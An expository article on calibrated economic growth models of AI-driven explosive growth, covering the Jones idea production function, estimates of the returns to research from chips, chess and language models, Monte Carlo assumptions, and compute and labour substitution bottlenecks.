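# How likely is explosive growth in calibrated models of AI? What the simulations assume, find and leave uncertain

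## Growth models, explosion conditions and the meaning of a simulated probability

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in modern times. In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), explosive growth means growth about ten times as fast, 30% a year or more, which would double world output in under three years. The idea that machines could cause this dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". More recently, economists and AI researchers have modelled how automation feeds back into growth. They calibrated their models (chose constants to match data on past growth, research and computing) and ran them many times with different constants. The share of runs that end in explosive growth varies between these exercises, from almost none to nearly all.

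### The idea production function

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It ties the speed of technical progress to the effort that goes into research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the level of a technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the research effort, which at first is the number of human researchers. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units of time. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the technology's growth rate, A^(−β) E^λ, so with β = 0.5 each doubling of A cuts the growth rate for a given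 number of researchers by about 29%.

A research staff of constant size therefore produces slower and slower growth. For growth to stay steady, the staff has to grow, and the technology then grows at r times the rate of the staff, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. An r of 1.2 means that each doubling of cumulative research input produces 1.2 doublings of the technology. As long as people do the research, even a high r does not cause explosive growth, because the number of researchers depends on population and schooling and does not rise sharply when A does.

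### When AI supplies the research effort

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that changes this. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems can do research as well as people. If an improvement halves the computing that one digital researcher needs, the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort is then the stock of chips, C, multiplied by software efficiency, a product usually called effective compute. Putting E = C × A into Jones's equation gives

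dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, with C constant, a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the technology improves, and the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the condition for it, λ > β, is the same as r > 1. When λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, growth slows. Google DeepMind researchers use the same condition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where they call hyperbolic growth on a fixed stock of computing a "software-only singularity", a term they take from a 2023 report by Tom Davidson.

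Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up when r is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. The sum of the doubling times, 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 and so on, is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first. If β is 0.72 instead, r is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 9% longer than the last.

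| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 93% | 100% | 109% |
| Time for 10 doublings (first doubling = 1) | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11 | 20 | 49 |
| Time for infinitely many | 15 | never | never |

In the right-hand column, the r = 0.83 technology starts at the same pace as the r = 1.2 technology and slows down throughout. It still doubles ten times, a thousandfold improvement, in the time the r = 1.2 technology takes to reach infinity. The threshold at r = 1 separates growth that speeds up from growth that slows, but it is a poor guide to how much progress occurs in the first few years.

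The speed also doesn't depend on r alone. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is again 1.2, but infinitely many doublings now take about 73 times the first doubling time instead of 15, because the speed depends on the difference between the exponents, not their ratio. This matters for calibration because, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the best-known estimates of research productivity determine λ/β but not whether both exponents are low or both high.

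Ord remarks that when A is defined as efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", a growing number of equally able researchers, and leaves out any gain in their individual ability. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also criticises this omission, arguing that if numbers can always substitute for ability, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes separating the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all from the output it gets per unit of computing on those tasks.

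### Tasks and bottlenecks

The share of tasks comes from an older framework in Aghion, Jones and Jones's 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny. They divide the production of goods into a long list of tasks, and do the same for the production of ideas. People can do every task, while machines can do only a fraction f, called the automation share. AI raises f.

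How much this helps depends on how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, an earlier and longer version of their review, give examples of both extremes. Extra left shoes are worth nothing without right ones, so σ is zero. Factory-made and handmade goods readily replace each other, so σ is high. When σ is below 1, the scarcest input limits the total. Aghion, Jones and Jones take this as the natural case. They argue that if σ were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating machines would cause explosive growth even without AI.

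Their formula limits the gains from partial automation. If σ = 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at every task they can do, while people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−f)², which is four when machines do half the tasks and a hundred when they do 90%. These gains are large, but they are finite and happen only once. Similarly, in research, a single rise in f raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, provided ideas get harder to find. If automation keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. Growth is then permanently higher but does not explode, because an explosion requires f to reach 1.

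If σ is exactly 1, however, Aghion and Jones's algebra allows a singularity even when both sectors are only partly automated. For example, if machines do half the tasks in goods production and half in research, and β is 0.5, the feedback is twice as strong as a singularity requires. So the disagreement about σ is also about whether a singularity depends on automating the last few tasks.

Aghion and colleagues list further obstacles. Ideas may become hard to find so quickly that even fully automated research slows down. Natural laws also limit some essential activities. Computing speed has risen about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. And if each invention displaces the last almost at once, firms lose the profit that motivates them to invent. Jones has since restated the bottleneck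 argument in *AI and Our Economic Future*: a desktop computer holds about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that σ has been low for computers as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about machines that could do every task, because no human task would then remain to form the bottleneck.

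### Capital as a second feedback loop

So far the extra researchers have come from better software, but they can also come from investment. Higher output pays for more investment in chips and machines, which carry out more research, and the resulting technology raises output again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if this economic loop and the technological loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

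The simplest version shows how much the second loop lowers the threshold for hyperbolic growth. Suppose machines do the research and output is A × K^α, where K is capital and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. If a constant share of output is saved, K grows along with output. Trammell and Korinek show that growth is then hyperbolic if λ/(1−α) exceeds β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1−α. With α at a third, about capital's historical share of income, the threshold for r drops from 1 to two thirds. If machines also take over production and only land and other natural resources stay scarce, with 5% of income, it drops to 0.05.

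Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same inequality in a slightly different way in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. This inequality is the main reason a model of the whole economy can produce explosive growth with returns to research that would be too low in a software-only model. It also makes the result depend on the large assumption that machines can replace people across nearly all of production.

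### Three events that share a name

Reports on this subject use "explosion" for at least three things.

**Output growth above 30% a year** is a condition on measured output. Erdil and Besiroglu define it as world output in a year exceeding 130% of its highest previous level, so recovery from a crash doesn't count. Growth can meet this condition without accelerating. In one of their models, technology stays constant and the economy uses its savings to build AI workers. If each worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of about 20% is enough for steady growth above 30% a year, and output never becomes infinite in finite time. The $15,000 figure is their rough estimate, based on the price of computing and the amount of computing a human brain does.

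In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising and output becomes infinite at a finite date, a singularity that Aghion and colleagues call a "Type II" growth explosion. (In their "Type I", growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date.) Hyperbolic growth can be very slow for a long time. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* shows world population taking 1,100 years to double from about 200 million, then 660 years, then 140, 60 and 40. These doubling times shrink roughly as hyperbolic growth requires, yet even the last corresponds to growth of under 2% a year. The pattern then broke as birth rates fell.

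Trammell and Korinek rule out a literal infinity on grounds of basic physics and ask only whether growth could follow a path towards one for a while. In Ord's r = 1.2 example, if the first doubling takes a year, the hundredth takes about nine hours, yet each turn of the loop must still include designing, training and testing a system. Ord shows that a singularity is possible only if the time per turn, or "generation time", shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it cannot fall below some minimum, the hyperbolic phase would end, perhaps after a great deal of progress.

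A **software intelligence explosion** is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, on a fixed stock of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion proper, which it defines as reaching infinite capability in finite time. Acceleration requires only that the growth rate currently rises with the level of technology, and it can stop later as bottlenecks tighten. The two coincide in Jones's equation with constant exponents, which may be why people often treat them as the same thing.

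Under other equations, technology can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where the growth rate keeps rising but the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. Because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum, infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

A software intelligence explosion can also have almost no effect on output. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where AI improves itself without limit at cognitive tasks but physical tasks remain essential. Output then explodes only if the new intelligence also finds ways to speed up the physical work. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy would pay for. Conversely, if r for software is below 1, progress on fixed hardware slows down, but the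 capital loop may still push output growth past 30%.

### What a Monte Carlo study measures

Nobody knows λ, β, σ or the future path of automation, so solving the equations once cannot show whether the event will occur. A Monte Carlo study instead gives each unknown input a range and a probability distribution, draws one value for each at random, solves the model and records whether the event occurred. The study repeats this process, typically thousands of times. The share of draws is the fraction of runs in which the event occurred.

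The choice of distribution can matter as much as the range. Modellers often use a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling is equally likely, for inputs they know only to within a factor of several. Suppose, for illustration, that r lies between 0.25 and 4. That range contains four doublings, two of them above 1, so a log-uniform distribution gives hyperbolic growth in 50% of draws. A uniform distribution over the same range, in which intervals of equal length are equally likely, gives 80%, even though the evidence about research is the same.

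Running more simulations does not make the input distributions less uncertain. Ten thousand draws estimate a share near 50% to within about one percentage point, but only for the distributions assumed. Drawing inputs independently can also produce unsupported combinations. If the evidence constrains λ/β much more tightly than λ or β alone, independent draws of the two will include many pairs whose ratio no data set supports. The evidence is also thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the dispute over r, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

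Some assumptions are also the same in every draw. If every run uses Jones's equation, the study gives no weight to Ord's A log A or any other form of feedback, and Ord argues that the assumed form then largely determines the result. The standard equation also holds λ constant however large the research effort becomes, so going from one billion digital researchers to two billion speeds up progress in the same proportion as going from one thousand to two thousand. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible because research divides into only so many useful simultaneous tasks, although the author still thinks a technological explosion is the likely result of automating research.

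The share of draws that end in explosive growth is therefore a probability about the world only for a reader who accepts both the model and the distributions. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They reached that figure by weighing arguments, and they caution against confidence in it because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. A reader can include this doubt about the model in the calculation. If 60% of a model's draws end in explosive growth, and the reader thinks its equations have a 50% chance of being roughly right and would put explosive growth at 10% if they are wrong, the reader's own probability is 35%.

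## Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all the research in a field, so estimates of r come from the history of research by people. They require two data series, one for the level of a technology and one for the effort that went into improving it. The calculation is easiest when both grew at steady rates, because r is then the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

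Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method. In one of their examples, US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. The method is quick, but it can be badly wrong when growth has not settled to a steady rate.

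### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The US data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with progress in several industries and in the economy as a whole. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, and assumed that λ is 1.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is slightly more than four doublings of the research workforce. Density doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of the workforce, so r is about 5. For the whole economy, the paper's central estimate of β, the inverse of r, is 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. At that value, productivity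 doubles only when research effort rises nearly ninefold.

A 2017 working-paper version by Bloom and colleagues also covers crop yields, where β is mostly between 2.5 and 7.2, equivalent to an r between 0.14 and 0.4. They measured the progress of US public companies by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, which gives an r between 0.6 and 1.1.

The figure for chips is high even though the productivity of chip researchers has fallen by about 7% a year, compared with 5% for researchers in general. This is because r depends on how much research productivity falls for each doubling of the technology, and chip density was growing by 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues explain that nearly every industry uses computing, and that demand for better chips drew in researchers faster than in any other part of the economy. Chip research therefore used up its easy ideas quickly, although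 it made more progress per idea than other fields did.

Part of the gap comes from the units. Chip density is measured in transistors per unit of area. If it were measured in transistors along a line instead, each doubling would count as half a doubling, and the same history would give an r of about 2.5. A doubling of productivity means that the whole economy produces twice the output from the same labour and capital, so the values 5 and 0.32 are not on a common scale. For software on fixed hardware, the threshold r = 1 applies only if doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the hardware can run.

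Even the long US series leaves these estimates uncertain. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones equation to its 66 yearly changes by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the constants that make the observed history most probable. They obtained an r of 0.25, close to the earlier figure. But research effort and productivity rose together so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that the series provides only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and a statistical test could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the research effort in the data had no effect on productivity. Accepting the 0.32 estimate therefore requires other grounds for believing that this research drove productivity.

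### Computer chess

Chess software offers much better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publicly records the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues used this number to measure research effort. To measure the level of the technology, they took 255 measurements of the program's playing strength between 2013 and 2024 and converted them into efficiency at a rate of about 100 rating points per doubling of computing speed.

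The fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. The estimate suggests slowing progress, but it is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1, so it does not rule out acceleration. Here the data did support a link between effort and progress (p = 0.004).

The naive method would have put r at 2.4, the ratio of annual growth in efficiency (55%) to annual growth in testing (23%). It fails here because it assumes steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency was still growing far faster than its long-run rate. With the fitted constants, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. The same error could affect estimates for any young field in which early gains came easily, which may include AI.

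The number of tests is also closer to a measure of computing than of researchers. If AI systems replaced the human developers but the tests ran on the same computers, the number of tests would not rise in proportion to the number of developers. An r of 0.83 for testing may therefore overstate the returns to adding researchers alone.

### AI software

The data for AI cover a shorter period and are less detailed. Erdil and colleagues studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and two older fields of software. For each field, they had a single average rate of efficiency improvement and a count of the people who had published on the subject. One growth rate cannot determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian inference, starting with a broad distribution for r, with 90% of its weight between 0.03 and 37, and using the one observation to narrow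 it.

The medians were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 1.08 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.54 for SAT solvers (programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions). The inputs can be rough. For example, the SAT solver figure assumes that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years, because hardware efficiency doubled about that often and a paper on the subject stated that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

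Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. Of the three fields they studied, only language models have an interval entirely above 1. Their estimates for computer vision (1.26) and reinforcement learning (about 1.2) are both lower than the 2024 medians from the same method.

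Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using a measure of research effort from inside a company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing a weight of two thirds, based on its share of the company's research budget, so combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The training efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96, half the estimate from publications.

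*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* obtains a similar central value, 1.07, by dividing the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research inputs. This follows the approach that Eth and Davidson took in 2025 in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, partly because published estimates of yearly efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten.

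| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Researchers | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| US economy, refitted | Researchers | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer chips | Researchers | about 5 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | Tests run | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
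| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Publications | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Publications | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | Publications | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | OpenAI staff and computing | about 0.96 | – | Ho and Whitfill |

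Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged the central estimates for Ho and Whitfill's three fields and obtained λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. This figure is prominent, and the paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the estimate adds no new data and is no more reliable than the publication counts behind it.

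Chan and colleagues also calculate that, in an explosion, AI progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months if efficiency initially took 4.5 months to double, r stayed constant and nothing else held research back. This result depends on the separate values of λ and β, which the data barely constrain. Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.29 to 6.02 for λ in computer vision. A λ of 1.40 would also mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months with a λ of 1 and more than four and a half years with the λ of 0.39 from computer chess.

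### Who counts as a researcher

Counts of authors or staff are a proxy for research effort, and it is often unclear whom to include. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not build a data series covering all the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to LEDs. The same problem arises with language models, which commonly use "residual connections". This idea owes much to computer vision research, but a count of papers on language leaves those researchers out.

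Such omissions bias r only if the missing researchers grew in number at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill think this is likely for their OpenAI figure, because academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. Including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r above 0.96. In a new field, a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. The chip estimate is also open to this criticism. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Guzey and colleagues, who argue that Bloom's results change under other reasonable measures of research, especially for chips.

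Progress may also attract researchers. If people move into a field because it looks promising, effort and progress will rise together even where extra effort achieves little. Economists usually deal with this by finding an outside event that changed the amount of research for reasons unrelated to how promising the field looked. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event in computer chess and found no convincing candidate, so they leave open whether their estimate is too high or too low.

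### Growth in computing

The most serious problem with applying the historical r to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers and their computers multiplied together in the past, whereas only the number of (digital) researchers would grow in the explosion.

Ho and Whitfill show how large the correction could be. They assume a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 1, and give computing a weight of two thirds. Doubling the number of researchers without adding hardware then raises research effort by only 26%, and the r that matters for an explosion is a third of the historical one. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the estimate from OpenAI's inputs drops to 0.32. Of the three 90% intervals from publications, only the one for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07.

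The weight of two thirds on computing is a guess. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, so computing made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises this to about 75%. Using a budget share as the weight also assumes competitive markets. If labour and computing are harder to substitute than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, fixed hardware eventually stops the acceleration whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily the two can be substituted, using data from four AI companies, but their two specifications gave opposite answers.

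Chan and colleagues use the uncorrected values, although they acknowledge that computing could be a bottleneck. They suggest ways around it, such as predicting large-scale results from small experiments, using better software to reduce the computing each experiment needs, and choosing research that depends less on computing. These are plausible, but nobody has yet measured their effect on r.

### Efficiency gains that need scale

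Growth in computing also affects measured progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saves a great deal of computing in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If computing had stopped growing, the same research would have produced a smaller gain. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that crediting the whole saving to research will bias estimates of r upwards.

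A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small-scale tests, which one of its members describes in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. The team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from smaller versions. If future advances are similar, a large staff of digital researchers would run short of computing for experiments before it ran short of ideas.

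Some omissions could instead make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of a model's main training run and ignore later improvements, such as further training on particular skills or better software for using tools. Like Ord's basic model, they also leave out gains in the ability of individual AI researchers.

Another problem is that the estimates measure reductions in the compute needed to train AI systems, while the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of efficiency, and Chan and colleagues think it is questionable to convert training efficiency into a number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which also start from historical returns, adjust r for several effects of this kind.

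### Extrapolation

The Jones equation was built for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation leaves out the limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel, which becomes important at that scale. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell in which the current level of software limits how much extra research can contribute, but its constants are even harder to estimate than those of the Jones equation.

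The exponents may not be constant. In cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that years of life saved per publication or clinical trial rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. An estimate from the first decade alone would have implied that ideas were getting easier to find. For AI, r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

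### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of the existing record would add little, because the inputs to AI research have never varied one at a time. They propose experiments on computing and data, in which a researcher can vary one input and hold the others fixed.

One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each improves the algorithms. If those with small budgets do nearly as well as the rest, computing deserves a much lower weight than two thirds, and most of the correction to r disappears. Another would take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. XLab's small-scale tests address the same issue. But Ho and Whitfill point out that the decisive version needs as much computing as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

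Another proposed experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing studies infer this from published results, in which algorithms and data changed together, but an experimenter could vary them separately. If better data explains most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion somewhat less likely, because more researchers do not automatically produce more data. They add that AI systems can also improve data by filtering it, generating new examples and building environments in which other systems practise.

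They doubt that experiments would settle the dispute, because the results would still have to go into a model that may be wrong. An experiment on budgets would also measure human researchers at today's scale, so its results would still have to be extrapolated to millions of AI systems.

Company records are another possible source of evidence. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that such figures measure activity, not r. An agent's workday may contribute much more or much less than a person's, and the company's computing power grew over the same period. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring more useful data from AI companies, including how they divide research spending between people, computing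 for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. The weight of computing can cut r by a factor of three, and Ho and Whitfill had to infer it from one company's budget for a single year.

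## Estimates of how far machines can replace researchers and other workers

Dividing r by three to allow for fixed hardware assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, is exactly 1. If σ is lower, fixed hardware eventually stops the acceleration, and if it is higher, the uncorrected r applies. σ also limits how much AI can raise output while people still do some of the work. Economists have many estimates of σ for machines and workers in general, but few for AI companies beyond one study from 2025.

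### The cap when some tasks stay human

Modellers usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity production function, so called because σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a version for research in which AI can do a fraction f of the tasks:

R = [f^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort, L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. The equation holds once there is enough AI labour for people to leave the automated tasks to machines.

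When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero as X grows. Only the human term is left, and research effort approaches a cap of

L × (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks. With σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and its output is capped at 10 times the human-only level, because all the researchers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and get ten times as much of each done. The cap rises with σ, to 100 times the human-only level at σ = 0.5, as in Aghion and colleagues' formula, and to about 370 times at σ = 0.61.

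| σ | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 370 | 130,000 |
| 0.67 | 8 | 1,100 | 1.1 million |

Small differences in σ matter more as σ approaches 1. The economic model *GATE* (2025) allows σ to range from 0.17 to 0.83, so the cap at 90% automation ranges from 16-fold to about 760,000-fold.

Reaching the cap also takes a lot of AI labour. With 90% automation and 100 AI researchers for every human, research effort rises 55-fold if σ is 0.5 and 68-fold if it is 0.61, so the choice between the two values makes little difference. But with 1,000 AI researchers for every human, the increases are 93-fold and about 210-fold.

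The cap rises if automation continues. At σ = 0.5, it quadruples each time the remaining human share halves. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes how bottlenecks make AI-driven growth gradually slow, an effect Jones and Tonetti study in a 2026 model. It adds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this slowdown.

### Running AI researchers and running their experiments

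The cap formula describes AI labour that works alongside people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that nobody has estimated σ for this case. If AI systems could do every research task, people would no longer be a bottleneck, but the systems would still need computing for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity that would then matter, between research labour of any kind and computing for experiments.

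They work out what a software intelligence explosion would require at different values of this σ, once AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation of Jones's equation, with γ as the weight of computing in research, the conditions are:

| σ between research labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as the technology improves. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

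### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company trying to minimize costs should shift towards computing as far as it can replace researchers. If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company that then uses four times as much computing per employee has a σ of 2, while one that uses only 1.4 times as much has a σ of 0.5.

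The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

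With computing itself as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make computing and research labour strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ using the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its biggest models, measured as research computing divided by the computing used for training. That estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

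The two versions disagree because they price computing differently. Over the period, research budgets shifted from wages toward computing. One version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell. If buyers spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting cheaper, they must be using it in place of something else. The other version uses the price of an experiment at frontier scale, which rose even relative to wages because training runs grew so quickly. Buyers spent a growing share on computing despite that rise, so they evidently find it hard to do without.

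The version based on raw computing has better data than the version based on frontier experiments. But if raw computing were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it drastically.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant throughout their data, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to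 final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of an experiment. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not bias either estimate of σ, but with a discrepancy this large there is little reason to trust that the ratio was constant.

The finding that computing can replace researchers, based on the estimate of 2.58, is also less robust than it appears. The estimate fell to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, and to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they used only data from 2020 onwards. In the version with frontier experiments, σ was close to zero or negative in every check, but all of these checks assume the same constant ratio.

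Causes outside the model could distort both estimates. For example, if researchers became better at using large amounts of computing, both their wages and the computing per employee would rise, and researchers and computing would look easier to substitute for each other than they are. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu predicted each company's wages from general wages for skilled workers in its area, which one company's research methods should not affect. The estimates still disagreed, at 2.77 for computing and 0.13 for frontier experiments.

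In a later paper with Cunningham and other colleagues (2026), Whitfill and Wu call the findings on substitution inconclusive. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they do not find overwhelming evidence for a bottleneck in experiments, data or computing, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

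### Values from the wider economy

Modellers lack a usable estimate of σ for AI research, so they have used estimates of how easily machines and buildings have replaced workers across the economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Korinek and Suh's 2024 model sets σ at 0.5, *GATE* at 0.61 and Davidson's 2023 model at 0.67. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.87 for such estimates and cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing.

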